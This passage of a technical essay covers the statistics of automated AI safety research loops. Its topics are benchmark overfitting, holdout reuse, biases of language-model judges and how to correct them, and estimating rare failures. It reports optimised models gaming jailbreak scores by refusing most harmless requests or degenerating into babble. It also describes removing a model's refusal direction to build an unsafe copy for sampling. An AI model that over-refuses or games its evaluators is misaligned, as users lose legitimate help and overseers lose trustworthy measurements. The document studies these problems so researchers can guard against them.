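A larger experiment on jailbreaks had a similar result. Three teams of eight agents each optimised for a different benchmark and together trained and scored 453 methods. The typical agent's best method closed 69% of the headroom in the HarmBench team, 24% in the JailbreakBench team and 79% in the StrongREJECT team. But when Chen and colleagues tested each team's winner on three benchmarks the team hadn't optimised for, the winner's average change in score was within 0.03 of zero. For each winner, one score rose and two fell.

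This experiment also shows that refusing everything is an easy way to raise a jailbreak score. On HarmBench, methods that failed the check on harmless requests closed 80.1% of the headroom, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. With the most extreme method, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

Retesting on new items from the same benchmark will expose a lucky score but not a gain that only works on that benchmark, because the new items share its format and loopholes. Retesting on a benchmark from another source can expose both problems, but a low score there doesn't show which one caused it.

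### Testing the finalists again

The simplest way to correct for luck is to retest the best few methods on items the loop hasn't used. In the earlier example, true effects have a standard deviation of 3 points and the budget is 30,000 responses. A loop could test 150 methods on 100 items each, then test the top 15 on 1,000 new items each. The winner of the second round would bring a real gain of about 6.6 points, compared with 5.5 for the better of the two single-round searches. Even when that standard deviation is 1 point, two rounds bring a slightly larger real gain than any single-round search in the table.

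The second score is still slightly too high because the loop picks the best of 15. In this example, the winner would show about 8 points on the new items. An unbiased estimate requires a third test that the loop runs only on the winner, which is how Chen and colleagues used the Petri audits.

The first round still eliminates some good methods. In this example, a method with a true value of 6 points, twice the standard deviation, would reach the final 15 only about 38% of the time. The search does well anyway because it usually includes several methods that good, and only one of them has to survive.

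If new items are scarce, a loop can sample new responses to the old items, but a method that happens to suit those items will keep its advantage.

Successive halving spreads the same idea over many rounds. It tests every method briefly, drops the worse half, doubles the number of items and repeats. With 128 methods and 30,000 responses, the first of seven rounds would give each method about 33 items, and the last would give the final two about 2,100 each. With 33 items the standard error is nearly 9 points, so a method with a true effect of 6 points has about a one-in-four chance of being dropped in the first round. When effects are small, a loop should start with longer tests and run fewer rounds. Successive halving also doesn't reduce training if every method has to finish training before its first test.

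Sequential tests save items by stopping a comparison once the result is clear. The threshold has to be stricter than usual, because checking repeatedly gives noise more chances to look like a real difference. If a loop checks five times at the usual 5% level, it will declare a difference between two equally good methods about 14% of the time. Testing at about 1.6% at each check brings the overall rate back to 5%.

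A 5% significance test limits false positives for one comparison, but a loop may make 150. If all 150 methods were useless and the loop compared each with the untrained model in a two-sided test at the 5% level, about four would appear to be significantly better. The standard correction divides the 5% by 150. This raises the minimum detectable difference from 2.8 standard errors to 4.4, so detecting the same difference requires about 2.5 times as many items. The correction may be worthwhile for a final claim, but it would probably discard too many good methods if used to choose what to try next.

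### Limiting what the scores reveal

If agents keep seeing scores on fresh test items, they can use each score to shape their next proposal. Later methods then gradually adapt to the test, even if nobody reads the items.

Blum and Hardt (2015) showed in *The Ladder* how much keeping the best of many noisy scores can inflate results in a machine learning contest. A contestant submits random answers many times, keeps the submissions that happened to score above chance, and answers each question by majority vote among them. On a true-or-false test with 200 questions, the best of 150 random submissions would get about 59%, while the majority vote would get about 69%. An agent that submits trained models can't combine answers this way, but it could still inflate its score to a lesser degree by repeatedly merging methods that scored well by luck.

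Their remedy, also called the Ladder, shows a new score only if the submission beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and rounds that score to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it shows the previous best again. With a margin of 10 points out of 100, the displayed score can rise only about ten times, so the contestant learns very little about the hidden answers however many submissions they make.

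A second version has no fixed margin and instead requires the new submission to win a paired comparison by more than one standard error. A change that makes no real difference would pass about 16% of the time. The rule resembles the one Gao and colleagues use in *AutoScientists*, but it gives no second run to a method that wins by a small margin, so it is more likely to reject a small real improvement. Blum and Hardt call their use of the significance test mainly heuristic, because contestants choose submissions in response to earlier scores and the test does not correct for the number of attempts.

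The Ladder's mathematical guarantee is too weak for a typical safety benchmark. With 150 submissions, a 10-point margin and 200 items, it ensures with 95% confidence only that the best score is within about 62 points of the truth. Reducing that to 20 points takes about 5,400 items. These are worst-case limits, and the Ladder did much better in Blum and Hardt's simulated attack with 4,000 hidden answers. But *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a more aggressive attack that makes the Ladder overfit badly when the sample is small. The paper proposes publishing an estimate from a random resample of the test data instead of the actual best score.

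In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) improved the guarantee by adding randomness. Halving the error takes about eight times as many items under the original bound, between five and six times as many under the new one, and four times as many when the methods are chosen in advance.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a reusable holdout, which researchers can reach only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. They can use the rest of the data freely. When a researcher asks for a score, the algorithm compares the results on the open data and the holdout. If they roughly agree, it returns the score from the open data, so the researcher learns only that the score held up on the holdout. If they disagree, it returns the holdout score with random noise added. The algorithm stops answering after a fixed number of disagreements.

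This suits a loop that mostly finds real improvements, because only disagreements use up the budget. But the guarantee again needs far more data than safety researchers have. To keep 150 answers within 10 points of the truth with 95% confidence, the theorem's constants require more than a million holdout items, even with a budget of one.

Yes-or-no answers are much more practical. Dwork and colleagues also analyse SparseValidate, which answers only yes or no and limits how many times it can give one of those answers. A safety loop could use it to check whether each new method beats the current best on the holdout, and stop after ten yeses. The agents' later choices could then depend on the holdout only through the pattern of answers. Allowing for every possible pattern, about 2,200 items would be enough to keep the holdout scores of all 150 methods within 10 points of the truth with 95% confidence.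 About 435 items would be enough if the agents had fixed all 150 methods in advance. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also proposes a yes-or-no holdout, designed for testing a wider range of hypotheses.

The drawback is that agents learn less from each experiment. In the loop by Chen and colleagues, the agents see a score for every benchmark, which helps them work out what to fix. A reasonable compromise would be to give agents detailed scores on one set of items and only yes-or-no answers on another. A 10-point guarantee is still too loose to confirm small improvements, and tightening it to 5 points would take four times as many items.

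People have sometimes reused a test heavily without much harm. Blum and Hardt examined a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality, which drew 1,785 valid submissions from 200 teams. Contestants saw their scores on 3,600 test photos, while another 8,400 decided the final ranking. Among the 50 best submissions, the visible scores were, if anything, slightly worse than the final ones, and the Ladder would have produced almost the same rankings. Blum and Hardt suggest that contestants who only check whether their latest attempt clearly beats their previous best are in effect already following the Ladder.

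The order of the top ten submissions was still mostly uncertain. Even with 8,400 photos, only two of the other nine differed significantly from the first after correction for multiple comparisons.

This is encouraging for automated research, but the conditions were much easier. The teams averaged about nine submissions each on a test with thousands of items. The agents in Chen and colleagues' sycophancy search made 221 proposals, shared results with each other, and used benchmarks of about 200 items.

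## Random and systematic errors of language-model judges

Larger tests and hidden scores protect an automated research loop against chance results, but not against a model judge that makes the same mistake every time. Averaging repeated calls to the judge reduces only its random errors. To find its systematic errors, a team needs to compare the judge's scores with more accurate grades, which usually come from people.

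### Telling the two kinds apart

A judge might detect 85% of unsafe responses and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones. If its errors are independent from one call to the next, a majority vote over three calls detects 94% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 0.7% of safe ones. The vote changes neither rate if the judge makes the same errors on every call.

Grading each response twice shows whether the judge's errors are mostly random or mostly systematic. The two verdicts would differ on about 26% of unsafe responses and 10% of safe ones if the errors were purely random, and would never differ if they were purely systematic. This check needs no human labels, but it measures only random errors, so a judge that gives the same verdict every time could still be missing 15% of unsafe responses.

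Random judge error seems to be small once a loop averages over many responses. The ±1.2-point margin for a single grade in *The Coin Flip Judge?* shrinks to ±0.12 when averaged over 100 conversations. The averages in the deception audits by Chen and colleagues had margins of about ±0.6. If their judge varies from call to call about as much as the one in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, that variation accounts for only about 4% of the variance in their averages.

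*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which studies judges of code quality, found similar stability. Rerunning an unchanged set of tests typically changed the result by at most one case, though the paper did not measure this variation carefully. Stability is weak evidence of accuracy, which was harder to establish because human experts scored only 15 of the 54 code directories. A model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. If that model and the judges make the same errors, comparing their scores will not reveal them.

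The evidence of systematic error in safety judges is stronger. Beyer and colleagues compared more than five million responses using HarmBench's judge, built on Llama 2 13B, and StrongREJECT's judge, built on Gemma 2B. The gap between the two judges' verdicts differed markedly among four models that all derive from Mistral 7B. A loop also compares variants of a single model, so a judge's systematic error may differ from one variant to another.

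Judge errors can also make a good method look worse than it is. Circuit breakers are a defence that disrupts a model's internal processing when it begins to produce harmful text. Beyer and colleagues cite a finding by Hughes and colleagues that judges wrongly flagged more responses from models with this defence than from ordinary models. An automated research loop that relied on such a judge might drop the defence because of failures that never happened.

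### Correcting for known error rates

If a team knows how often its judge errs, it can work out what the judge will report:

observed rate = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate.

If a judge catches 85% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable responses, a model that fails on 10% of prompts will appear to fail on 13%. If training cuts the true rate fivefold, to 2%, the observed rate falls only by about half, to 6.6%, and about three quarters of the flagged responses are false alarms.

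Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

Here the denominator is 0.80, so the correction turns 13% back into 10% and 6.6% back into 2%. It also divides the error in the observed rate by 0.80, which makes the interval 25% wider. If the team has to estimate the judge's error rates, the interval widens further. The table shows both effects for the improved model on 200 responses. The last row assumes that people graded 100 earlier responses and found 10 unsafe and 90 safe.

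| How the team grades the responses | Estimated failure rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| People grade all 200 | 2% | ±1.9 points |
| Judge, uncorrected | 6.6% | ±3.4 points |
| Judge, corrected with exactly known error rates | 2% | ±4.3 points |
| Judge, corrected with estimated error rates | 2% | ±7.0 points |

The uncorrected interval is narrower than the corrected ones, but it runs from 3.2% to 10% and so misses the true rate. The corrected intervals include it but are too wide to be much use. (A failure rate can't be negative, so the last one really runs from 0 to 9%.)

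If the judge has the same error rates on two models, a loop can rank the models without the correction, but the errors still make the difference between them harder to detect. With perfect grades on 200 responses per model, the fall from 10% to 2% is 3.4 standard errors. With this judge it is 2.2, with or without the correction, so a team would need about 2.5 times as many responses to get back to 3.4.

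### Certifying a model with a few human labels

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, apply this correction to a pass-or-fail decision, such as whether a model's failure rate is below a limit α. People label a small sample of responses. The team runs the judge on that sample to estimate its detection rate *D* and false-alarm rate *F*, and then has the judge grade a much larger sample of *N* responses. A model sitting exactly at the limit would have an observed failure rate of

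*a* = *F* + (*D* − *F*)α.

To allow for sampling error, the model passes only if its observed rate is below

*a* − 1.645 × √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*N* + α²*D*(1 − *D*)/*n*₁ + (1 − α)²*F*(1 − *F*)/*n*₀),

where *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers of labelled responses that people found unsafe and safe. The factor of 1.645 keeps the chance of passing a model at the limit to about 5%. The last two terms under the root are the uncertainty about the judge.

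One of their simulated settings has a limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge grades. If the judge has a true positive rate of 85% and a false positive rate of 5%, a model at the limit would have an observed rate of 25%, the same as its true rate. If the team knew the judge's error rates exactly, a model would pass with an observed rate below 24.3%. Because the team has to estimate them from 100 labels, the observed rate must be below 20.7%. The labels account for about 97% of the variance, so more judge grades would hardly help.

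Feng and colleagues also work out when this test is more likely to pass a safe model than a test based on the human labels alone. If the model's true failure rate is *R*, the judge helps only when

(*D* − *F*)² > [α²*D*(1 − *D*)/*R* + (1 − α)²*F*(1 − *F*)/(1 − *R*)] / [*R*(1 − *R*)].

For a limit of 10% and a model just under it, the left side is 0.64 and the right side is 0.62, so the judge barely helps. If the model's true failure rate is 5%, the right side is 1.39, so the team would do better to ignore the judge's 10,000 grades and use the 100 human labels.

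The method was tested on toxic comments and hate speech, with a Llama model with 8 billion parameters judging the errors of small classifiers. It was also tested on SafeRLHF, a dataset of model responses with human safety labels, using judges with 8 and 70 billion parameters. It wrongly passed unsafe models about 5% of the time. With a reliable judge, it passed safe models considerably more often than a test using only the human labels. A version given the judge's true error rates always did better, and a different method, prediction-powered inference, usually did too.

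### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) also combines many judge grades with a few human ones, but without estimating detection and false-alarm rates. It takes the judge's average grade over all responses and corrects it by the average difference between judge and human grades on the responses that people also graded. Suppose a judge flags 130 of 1,000 responses as unsafe. People grade a random 100 of the 1,000 and find 9 unsafe, while the judge flagged 12 of the same 100. The judge's rate is 3 points too high on this sample, so the estimate is 13% − 3% = 10%.

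A refinement called PPI++ also gives the judge's grades a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how well they follow the human grades. A useless judge gets a weight near 0, so with enough data the estimate is never less precise than one based on the human labels alone.

For a model that fails 10% of the time, 100 human labels alone give a 95% margin of ±5.9 points. Adding 900 responses graded only by a judge that flags 85% of failures and 5% of other responses narrows the margin to ±4.3 with PPI++. Correcting for the judge's estimated error rates instead gives ±6.3, which is worse than not using the judge at all, because this method uses the human labels only to assess the judge and ignores their direct evidence of how often the model fails. Feng and colleagues accept the loss of precision because their method shows what is wrong with a judge and helps a team choose a better one.

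Arawjo's software, evalstats, applies PPI to nine common statistical tests. In the simulations behind it, an ordinary test without this correction found a nonexistent difference about 37% of the time, even though the judge's pass-or-fail grades had a Cohen's κ of 0.81. Cohen's κ is 0 for agreement by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and researchers conventionally call 0.81 "almost perfect". The 37% figure depends on the biases Arawjo gave the simulated judges, so it isn't an estimate for any real judge.

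For scores on a scale such as 1 to 5, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, and their rate returned to the usual 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. This is probably because a judge with little random error has narrow error bars, which make even a small bias look significant. Reducing a judge's random errors can therefore make its systematic errors more misleading. The PPI versions of the tests kept false findings near 5% across 2,046 simulated scenarios per test, including some with several biases combined.

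One of Arawjo's examples, which uses synthetic data, closely resembles what a safety loop might face. A developer changes a model's instructions to make its writing plainer. This truly improves the responses by 1.5 points out of 25 but also shortens them. The judge favours long responses, so over 60 test cases it scores the new version 0.08 points lower. The developer then grades 15 responses from each version by hand. The judge's agreement with these grades is 0.83, which looks reassuring, but the corrected estimate is a gain of 1.43 points, with an interval of 0.53 to 2.32. The correction does not require the developer to suspect that length is the problem.

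For PPI to work, people must label a random sample, and for a paired comparison they must label both models' responses to the same prompts. The team must also tune the judge on other data, or it will look more accurate on the labelled sample than it really is. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels per model, and the software's minimum of 15 items applies to labels too. A judge that agrees with all 30 labels could still err on nearly 10% of responses.

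### How many labels a judge can save

The value of a judge depends on ρ², the squared correlation between its grades and human ones. With *n* human labels among *N* responses, Arawjo gives

effective number of labels = *n* / (1 − ρ²(1 − *n*/*N*)).

Arawjo advises aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, which makes the labels worth about 1.5 times as many, and not using the judge if ρ² is below 0.2. But ρ² can vary even for the same judge. The table applies the formula to 100 labels among 1,000 responses, always with a judge that has an 85% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate.

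| True failure rate | Observed rate | Flagged responses that are truly unsafe | ρ² | What 100 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 94% | 0.65 | 239 labels |
| 10% | 13% | 65% | 0.51 | 185 labels |
| 2% | 6.6% | 26% | 0.20 | 122 labels |

As a research loop makes the model safer, real failures become rarer but the judge's false alarms continue, so its scores become less informative. A team that checked its judge on the untrained model would have found it well worth using, but by the end of a successful search the same judge would barely meet Arawjo's minimum.

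Dorner and colleagues proved in 2024 that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method of correcting the judge can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. In a pass-or-fail safety test, this condition holds when the judge is wrong at least as often as the model behaves unsafely.

The limit is easy to derive for PPI. Suppose the model fails on a share *f* of responses, where *f* is less than half, and a better-than-chance judge is wrong equally often. The judge is most useful if it catches every failure and all its errors are false alarms. It then flags a share 2*f* of responses, half of them wrongly, which gives ρ² = (1 − 2*f*)/(2(1 − *f*)). Even with unlimited judge grades, each human label is worth 2(1 − *f*) labels used without the judge. This is 1.8 when the model fails 10% of the time, and always less than 2.

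A strong judge grading a small, safe model can run into the same limit as a weak judge grading a strong model. The judge in the table gives the right verdict about 95% of the time. This makes it more accurate than a model that behaves safely 90% of the time, but less accurate than one that behaves safely 98% of the time. For the safer model, even unlimited judge grades would make each label worth only about 1.26 labels used alone.

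### Optimisation changes the errors

All these corrections assume that the labelled responses resemble the ones the judge will grade. An automated research loop breaks this assumption because each method it tests changes how the model responds. Beyer and colleagues warn that a defence can move a model's responses far outside the data on which the judge was trained.

A method that changes only a model's style can appear to reduce failures. If the model fails 50% of the time before and after training, but the new style lowers the judge's detection rate from 85% to 61%, a drop as large as the biggest that Eiras and colleagues found, the observed failure rate falls from 45% to 33%. Correcting both figures with the judge's old error rates turns this 12-point drop into a 15-point drop, from 50% to 35%, so a useless method appears to close 30% of the headroom.

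This can happen even if judge errors average out to zero across methods, because the loop picks the methods that the errors favour. The bell-curve model used earlier for random noise also works here. If the true effects of 150 methods have a standard deviation of 3 points and the judge's bias towards each method has the same standard deviation, the winner will show a gain of 11 points, of which 5.5 are real. This holds even with unlimited test items, and a retest with the same judge would show the same 11 points. With 1,000 methods, the winner would show a gain of almost 14 points, half of it still due to the judge's bias.

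The judge's average error before the search is therefore a poor guide to its error on the winner. The size of the effect in real loops is uncertain. A standard deviation of 3 points is a guess, although it is small compared with the differences of up to 24 points that Beyer and colleagues found between two judges across models.

Small details of the grading can also make a method look safer than it is. According to Beyer and colleagues, some researchers grade only a fixed length of each response. If a method teaches the model to begin with a long, careful introduction, the harmful part may come after the cutoff and go ungraded. Beyer and colleagues recommend grading the full response, which removes this particular problem.

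### When the judge is right that babble is harmless

In the week-long searches on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues scored each submission with Petri audits of 548 conversations. They expected a model that had broken down into babble to score well, because its text would contain nothing harmful for the judge to flag, so they added a coherence gate that doesn't use a judge.

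The gate counts a response as degenerate if it has fewer than three words or if the number of distinct words is less than 40% of the total. A conversation counts as degenerate only if all the model's attempts at it are. The gate compares a submission's coherence with the untrained model's using the same interval rule as the capability gate. If all 548 conversations run, a submission fails if at least 11 conversations (about 2%) are degenerate on the smaller model, or at least 8 (about 1.5%) on the larger one.

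Human labels wouldn't have solved this problem, because people grading the babble for harm would have agreed with the judge and PPI would have had nothing to correct. The judge's verdict is accurate, and the mistake is to treat a lack of harm as good behaviour. A team needs a separate measure of whether the model is still useful.

The evidence doesn't show how much the gate mattered. In the search on the smaller model, 63 of the 73 rejected submissions failed only because they refused harmless requests too often, so at most 10 failed the coherence gate. Babble may have been rare anyway, or the agents may have avoided it because they knew it would fail.

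A model can also score well by refusing too much. In that case, the submission with the highest safety score on the smaller model scored 48, compared with 22 for the best one that passed every gate. But three of the four gates that Chen and colleagues added for these searches rely on the judge's ratings of the same audit conversations. These gates check for over-refusal, whether the model recognises that it is being tested, and whether any one type of failure has got worse. Only the fourth, the coherence gate, is independent of the judge.

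### Keeping judge errors under control

A team can label new responses during the search instead of relying on labels collected before it. In the style example above, combining 100 human labels of the trained model's responses with 1,000 judge grades would give an estimate near the true 50%, with a margin of about ±8 points. That is precise enough to show that the apparent improvement to 35% is false. Like other checks by hand, this is practical only for the finalists.

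Correcting separately for each kind of response might require fewer new labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a version of its method that allows the judge's error rates to differ between kinds of response. A judge might detect 95% of unsafe responses written as blunt instructions but only 71% of those written as educational material. If training raises the share of the second kind from 20% to 80%, overall detection falls from 90% to 76%, even though neither rate has changed. A separate correction for each kind would still be accurate, but it would fail if training produced a kind of response that nobody had labelled.

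Using several judges helps only to the extent that their mistakes differ. Feng and colleagues found some support for combining verdicts. On toxic comments, a combination of different prompts detected more of the bad responses and raised fewer false alarms than either of two single prompts.

But judges often err in the same direction, as Bowkis and colleagues' argument would suggest. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* used judges from only one model family, but notes that earlier research found other families biased in the same directions. Arawjo also describes a study of student writing in which the researcher combined several judges, tested them on separate data and had two people grade a random sample. The judges reached "substantial agreement" with people, yet their uncorrected scores produced a highly significant finding that was false. Agreement between judges therefore doesn't prove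 that they are right, though disagreement is a useful warning.

Rule-based checks don't share the judges' blind spots, but they only catch failures their designers anticipated. The coherence gate catches a model that repeats itself but would pass one that outputs random, different words, though the capability gate would probably catch the second model. None of these checks would detect fluent, harmful advice in a style that the judge tends to pass as safe.

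Some benchmarks combine a judge with such a safeguard. One of the hallucination tests in Chen and colleagues' main study uses a trained detector to find claims that the source doesn't support, and also checks that the response is useful, so a model can't score well by saying nothing. The researchers also inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand before accepting any benchmark. This would reveal a common scoring fault, but if a judge erred on 5% of responses, a sample of 25 would contain no errors about 28% of the time. The inspection also took place before the search, in which the agents changed how the models respond.

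## Measuring failures that happen rarely

A test of several hundred responses can easily contain no failures, just as a hand check of 25 can easily contain no judge errors. A model that fails once in a million responses would pass almost any benchmark, but it would fail about 1,000 times a day if it gave a billion responses a day. To reduce such failures, an automated research loop first needs a score that can detect them.

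### Bounding a failure rate and comparing two

If a model fails at rate *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n* (the rule of three). For example, a perfect score on 200 items is compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.5%. The rule assumes that the judge detects every failure. If it detects only 85% of them, the bound rises to about 3.5/*n*.

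A loop has to compare methods, which takes far more trials. For small failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, 80% power requires

trials per model ≈ 7.84 × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where 7.84 is the square of the familiar 2.8. Detecting a fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 takes about 47,000 trials per model. The old model then fails about 47 times and the new one about 24 times, and those counts are just large enough to tell apart. At rates ten times lower, it takes ten times as many trials to collect the same number of failures.

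| Failure rate | Trials without a failure to show the rate is lower | Trials per model to detect a halving | Trials to test 150 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 4,700 | 700,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 47,000 | 7 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 470,000 | 70 million |

Giving both models the same prompts helps little if every prompt has a small chance of causing a failure, because the models will rarely fail on the same ones. A complete fix is easier to detect than a partial one, but detecting a drop from 1 in 1,000 to zero still takes about 8,000 trials per model. The judge also has to be very accurate. If 1 in 1,000 responses is a real failure, a judge that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 safe responses will produce about as many false alarms as there are real failures.

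An automated research loop can work with less than 80% power in each comparison, but it would still need about 10,000 trials of each of these two methods to pick the better one 90% of the time. If 150 methods each failed once in 1,000 responses on average, and each was tested with 200 trials, about 123 of them would show no failures.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some failures have no benchmark, because they are new in the most capable models or were too minor in weaker ones for anyone to build a test. Without benchmarks, their agents "have nothing to hill-climb against". They also expect some failures to appear only after an agent has worked for days. If each trial took a day, 47,000 trials would take a single agent about 129 years. They suggest improving estimates of small probabilities, training a model to forecast the next generation's failures from those of earlier ones, and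 building a tool that turns a few examples of a new failure into a test that reliably brings it out.

### Importance sampling

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies how to estimate how often a model's output has some property when its inputs come from a known distribution. If the probability of that property is far below 1/*n*, *n* random samples will almost always include no examples of it, so they can't distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰. The paper examines a simple case, the chance that a random input makes one particular token the model's most probable next token. One way to estimate this chance, called importance sampling, is to search for inputs that tend to produce the token, sample them more often than they would normally occur, and give each success a correspondingly smaller weight.

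Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply importance sampling to a model's responses while keeping the prompt fixed. They start by making an unsafe version of the model. They compare its internal activations on harmful and harmless prompts, take the average difference as a "refusal direction", and partly remove that direction while the model runs, so that it refuses less often. To keep the unsafe version close to the original, they can blend the two models' next-token probabilities and switch back to the original after the first part of a response. A search over a tenth of the requests chooses the settings. They then sample *k* responses from the unsafe version, have a judge grade them, and calculate

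estimated failure rate = (1/*k*) × the sum of *p*(response)/*q*(response) over the harmful responses,

where *p* is the probability of the response under the original model and *q* its probability under the unsafe version.

Suppose the original model answers a request harmfully once in 10,000 times and the unsafe version once in 10. About 50 of 500 responses from the unsafe version will be harmful. If each has a weight of 1/1,000, the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of about 13% of that value. Sampling 500 responses directly from the original model would find no failures 95% of the time.

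In practice the weights vary, which makes the estimate less precise. The original model may also sometimes write a kind of harmful response that the unsafe version hardly ever writes. Most samples will miss it, so the estimate will usually be too low. If it turns up, its very large weight will make the estimate much too high.

Angell and colleagues tested five open-weight models on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, without any jailbreak. For reference, they also sampled 10,000 responses per request directly from each model. The table shows how many requests got at least one response that the judge labeled harmful.

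| Model | Single most probable response | 10,000 sampled responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than Qwen2.5 7B on this measure with few responses per request, but the order reversed after about 1,000 responses per request. Some of the failures that appeared with more responses may be judge errors, because false alarms also add up over repeated attempts. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the judge wrongly flags fewer than one safe response in 10,000, at least with Olmo's style of refusal.

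The importance-sampling estimates generally matched the reference with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. The method did at least as well as direct sampling on 20 leading questions for sycophancy and another 20 for hallucination. Its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer of the two.

However, the reference sample gives imprecise estimates where failures are rare. Ten failures in 10,000 responses give a 95% interval from about 1 in 2,100 to 1 in 540, and a single failure gives an interval from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. The comparison also leaves out requests with no failures in the reference sample. So the experiment supports the method at rates around 1 in 1,000, but can't show that an estimate near 1 in 10,000 is right to within a factor of two.

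In an automated research loop, the published procedure would still take 47 million responses to test 150 proposals, at 1,000 responses to each of 313 requests. A loop could use fewer per request if it only needed the average failure rate across requests, but that average depends heavily on wording. When Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 harmless-looking rewrites of each request, the failure probability often changed by orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated failure rate was below 1 in a million on the original wording and 19% on the worst rewrite. Even if the other wordings never failed, the average over the 26 would be 0.7%. Importance sampling reduces the noise from sampling responses, but the result depends far more on whether the test includes that one wording.

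Safety training could also make the estimator unreliable. Many of the jailbreak defences that Chen and colleagues' agents found combine safety training with edits to the refusal direction. After such an edit, removing that direction may no longer make the model unsafe. The estimated failure rate could then fall even if the method hadn't reduced the real one, and an automated research loop would favour that method.

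### Checking the estimates against known probabilities

To measure an estimator's error, researchers need rare events whose true probability they know. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) mostly uses the appearance of a chosen token within the next 10 to 50 tokens. A model assigns a probability to that token at every step, even when it generates a different one, so researchers can calculate the true rate quite precisely down to about one in a billion.

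Their method trains a copy of the model to produce the event more often. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original, and its strength is adjusted during training according to how uneven the importance weights are. They then sample from the copy and reweight the samples, as Angell and colleagues do. Training can start without any examples of the event because it uses a smooth stand-in, such as the token's average log-probability.

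GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million parameters, produces some tokens only once in 10 million to 100 million attempts. For these tokens, about 1,100 responses of 50 tokens each were enough to put 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true rate, while direct sampling needed about 92 million responses. Training the copy takes another 38,400 responses, which makes the saving smaller, but it is still more than 800-fold.

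The method loses this advantage when failures are more common. In a test where the failure was three words appearing in a set order, it took more than twice as much compute as direct sampling when the failure occurred about once in 10,000 attempts, and roughly 60 times as much at about 1 in 400. A loop would also have to train a new copy for every proposal. Researchers estimating how often a model deceives its user have no stand-in as simple as the probability of one token, though a likelihood-based safety score might work if it tracked the behaviour well enough.

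### Reaching the rare event in stages

*Subset simulation* is another way to reach a rare event. It splits the event into steps that are each fairly common. If 10% of prompts produce a response longer than 1,000 words, 10% of those produce one longer than 3,000, and 10% of those one longer than 10,000, then 1 in 1,000 prompts passes the last threshold. At each stage, the researcher keeps the prompts that passed and changes them slightly to find more like them.

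*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to estimate how often models write excessively long or repetitive responses. It generates prompts by turning random numbers into tokens, which gives every model the same prompt distribution and requires no access to the models' weights. It reports estimates from as few as 200 evaluations. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies a similar approach to Wu and Hilton's single-token problem, at probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. It also proposes a scoring rule for comparing estimators that accounts for the different consequences of missed failures and false alarms.

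Subset simulation avoids training a new unsafe copy for every proposal, but its errors accumulate over the stages. If each stage tested 100 prompts and 10 passed, the standard error would be at least 30% of the estimate after one stage and about 50% after three. The true error would be larger, because prompts made by slightly changing other prompts are not independent.

It also needs a score that rises gradually as failure gets closer. Response length does this, but it is hard to score how close a polite refusal is to dangerous advice. The estimated rate applies only to the chosen prompts. Eshra and colleagues stress that theirs are controlled reference measures and don't estimate how often the behaviour happens in deployment.

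### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast failures in a large deployment from a small test. They first estimate the probability *p* that each test prompt produces the bad behaviour. They convert it to a score,

score = −log(−log *p*),

and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

log(share of prompts with a higher score) = *a* × score + *b*.

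Extending the line gives the score to expect from the riskiest prompt in a larger set.

For example, suppose 1% of prompts have a failure probability *p* above 1 in a million, and 0.1% have one above 1 in 10,000. The threshold's −log *p* is then a third lower for the top 0.1% than for the top 1%. If it keeps falling by a third with every tenfold increase in prompts, the riskiest of 10,000 prompts should fail about once in 460 attempts, and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in 60.

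The forecast assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover users who adapt their attacks to the model. It also assumes that the ten riskiest test prompts already lie on the straight part of the curve.

Jones and colleagues had a language model write prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They then used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value 72% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so a minority must have been wrong by much more. About a third of all the forecasts were underestimates.

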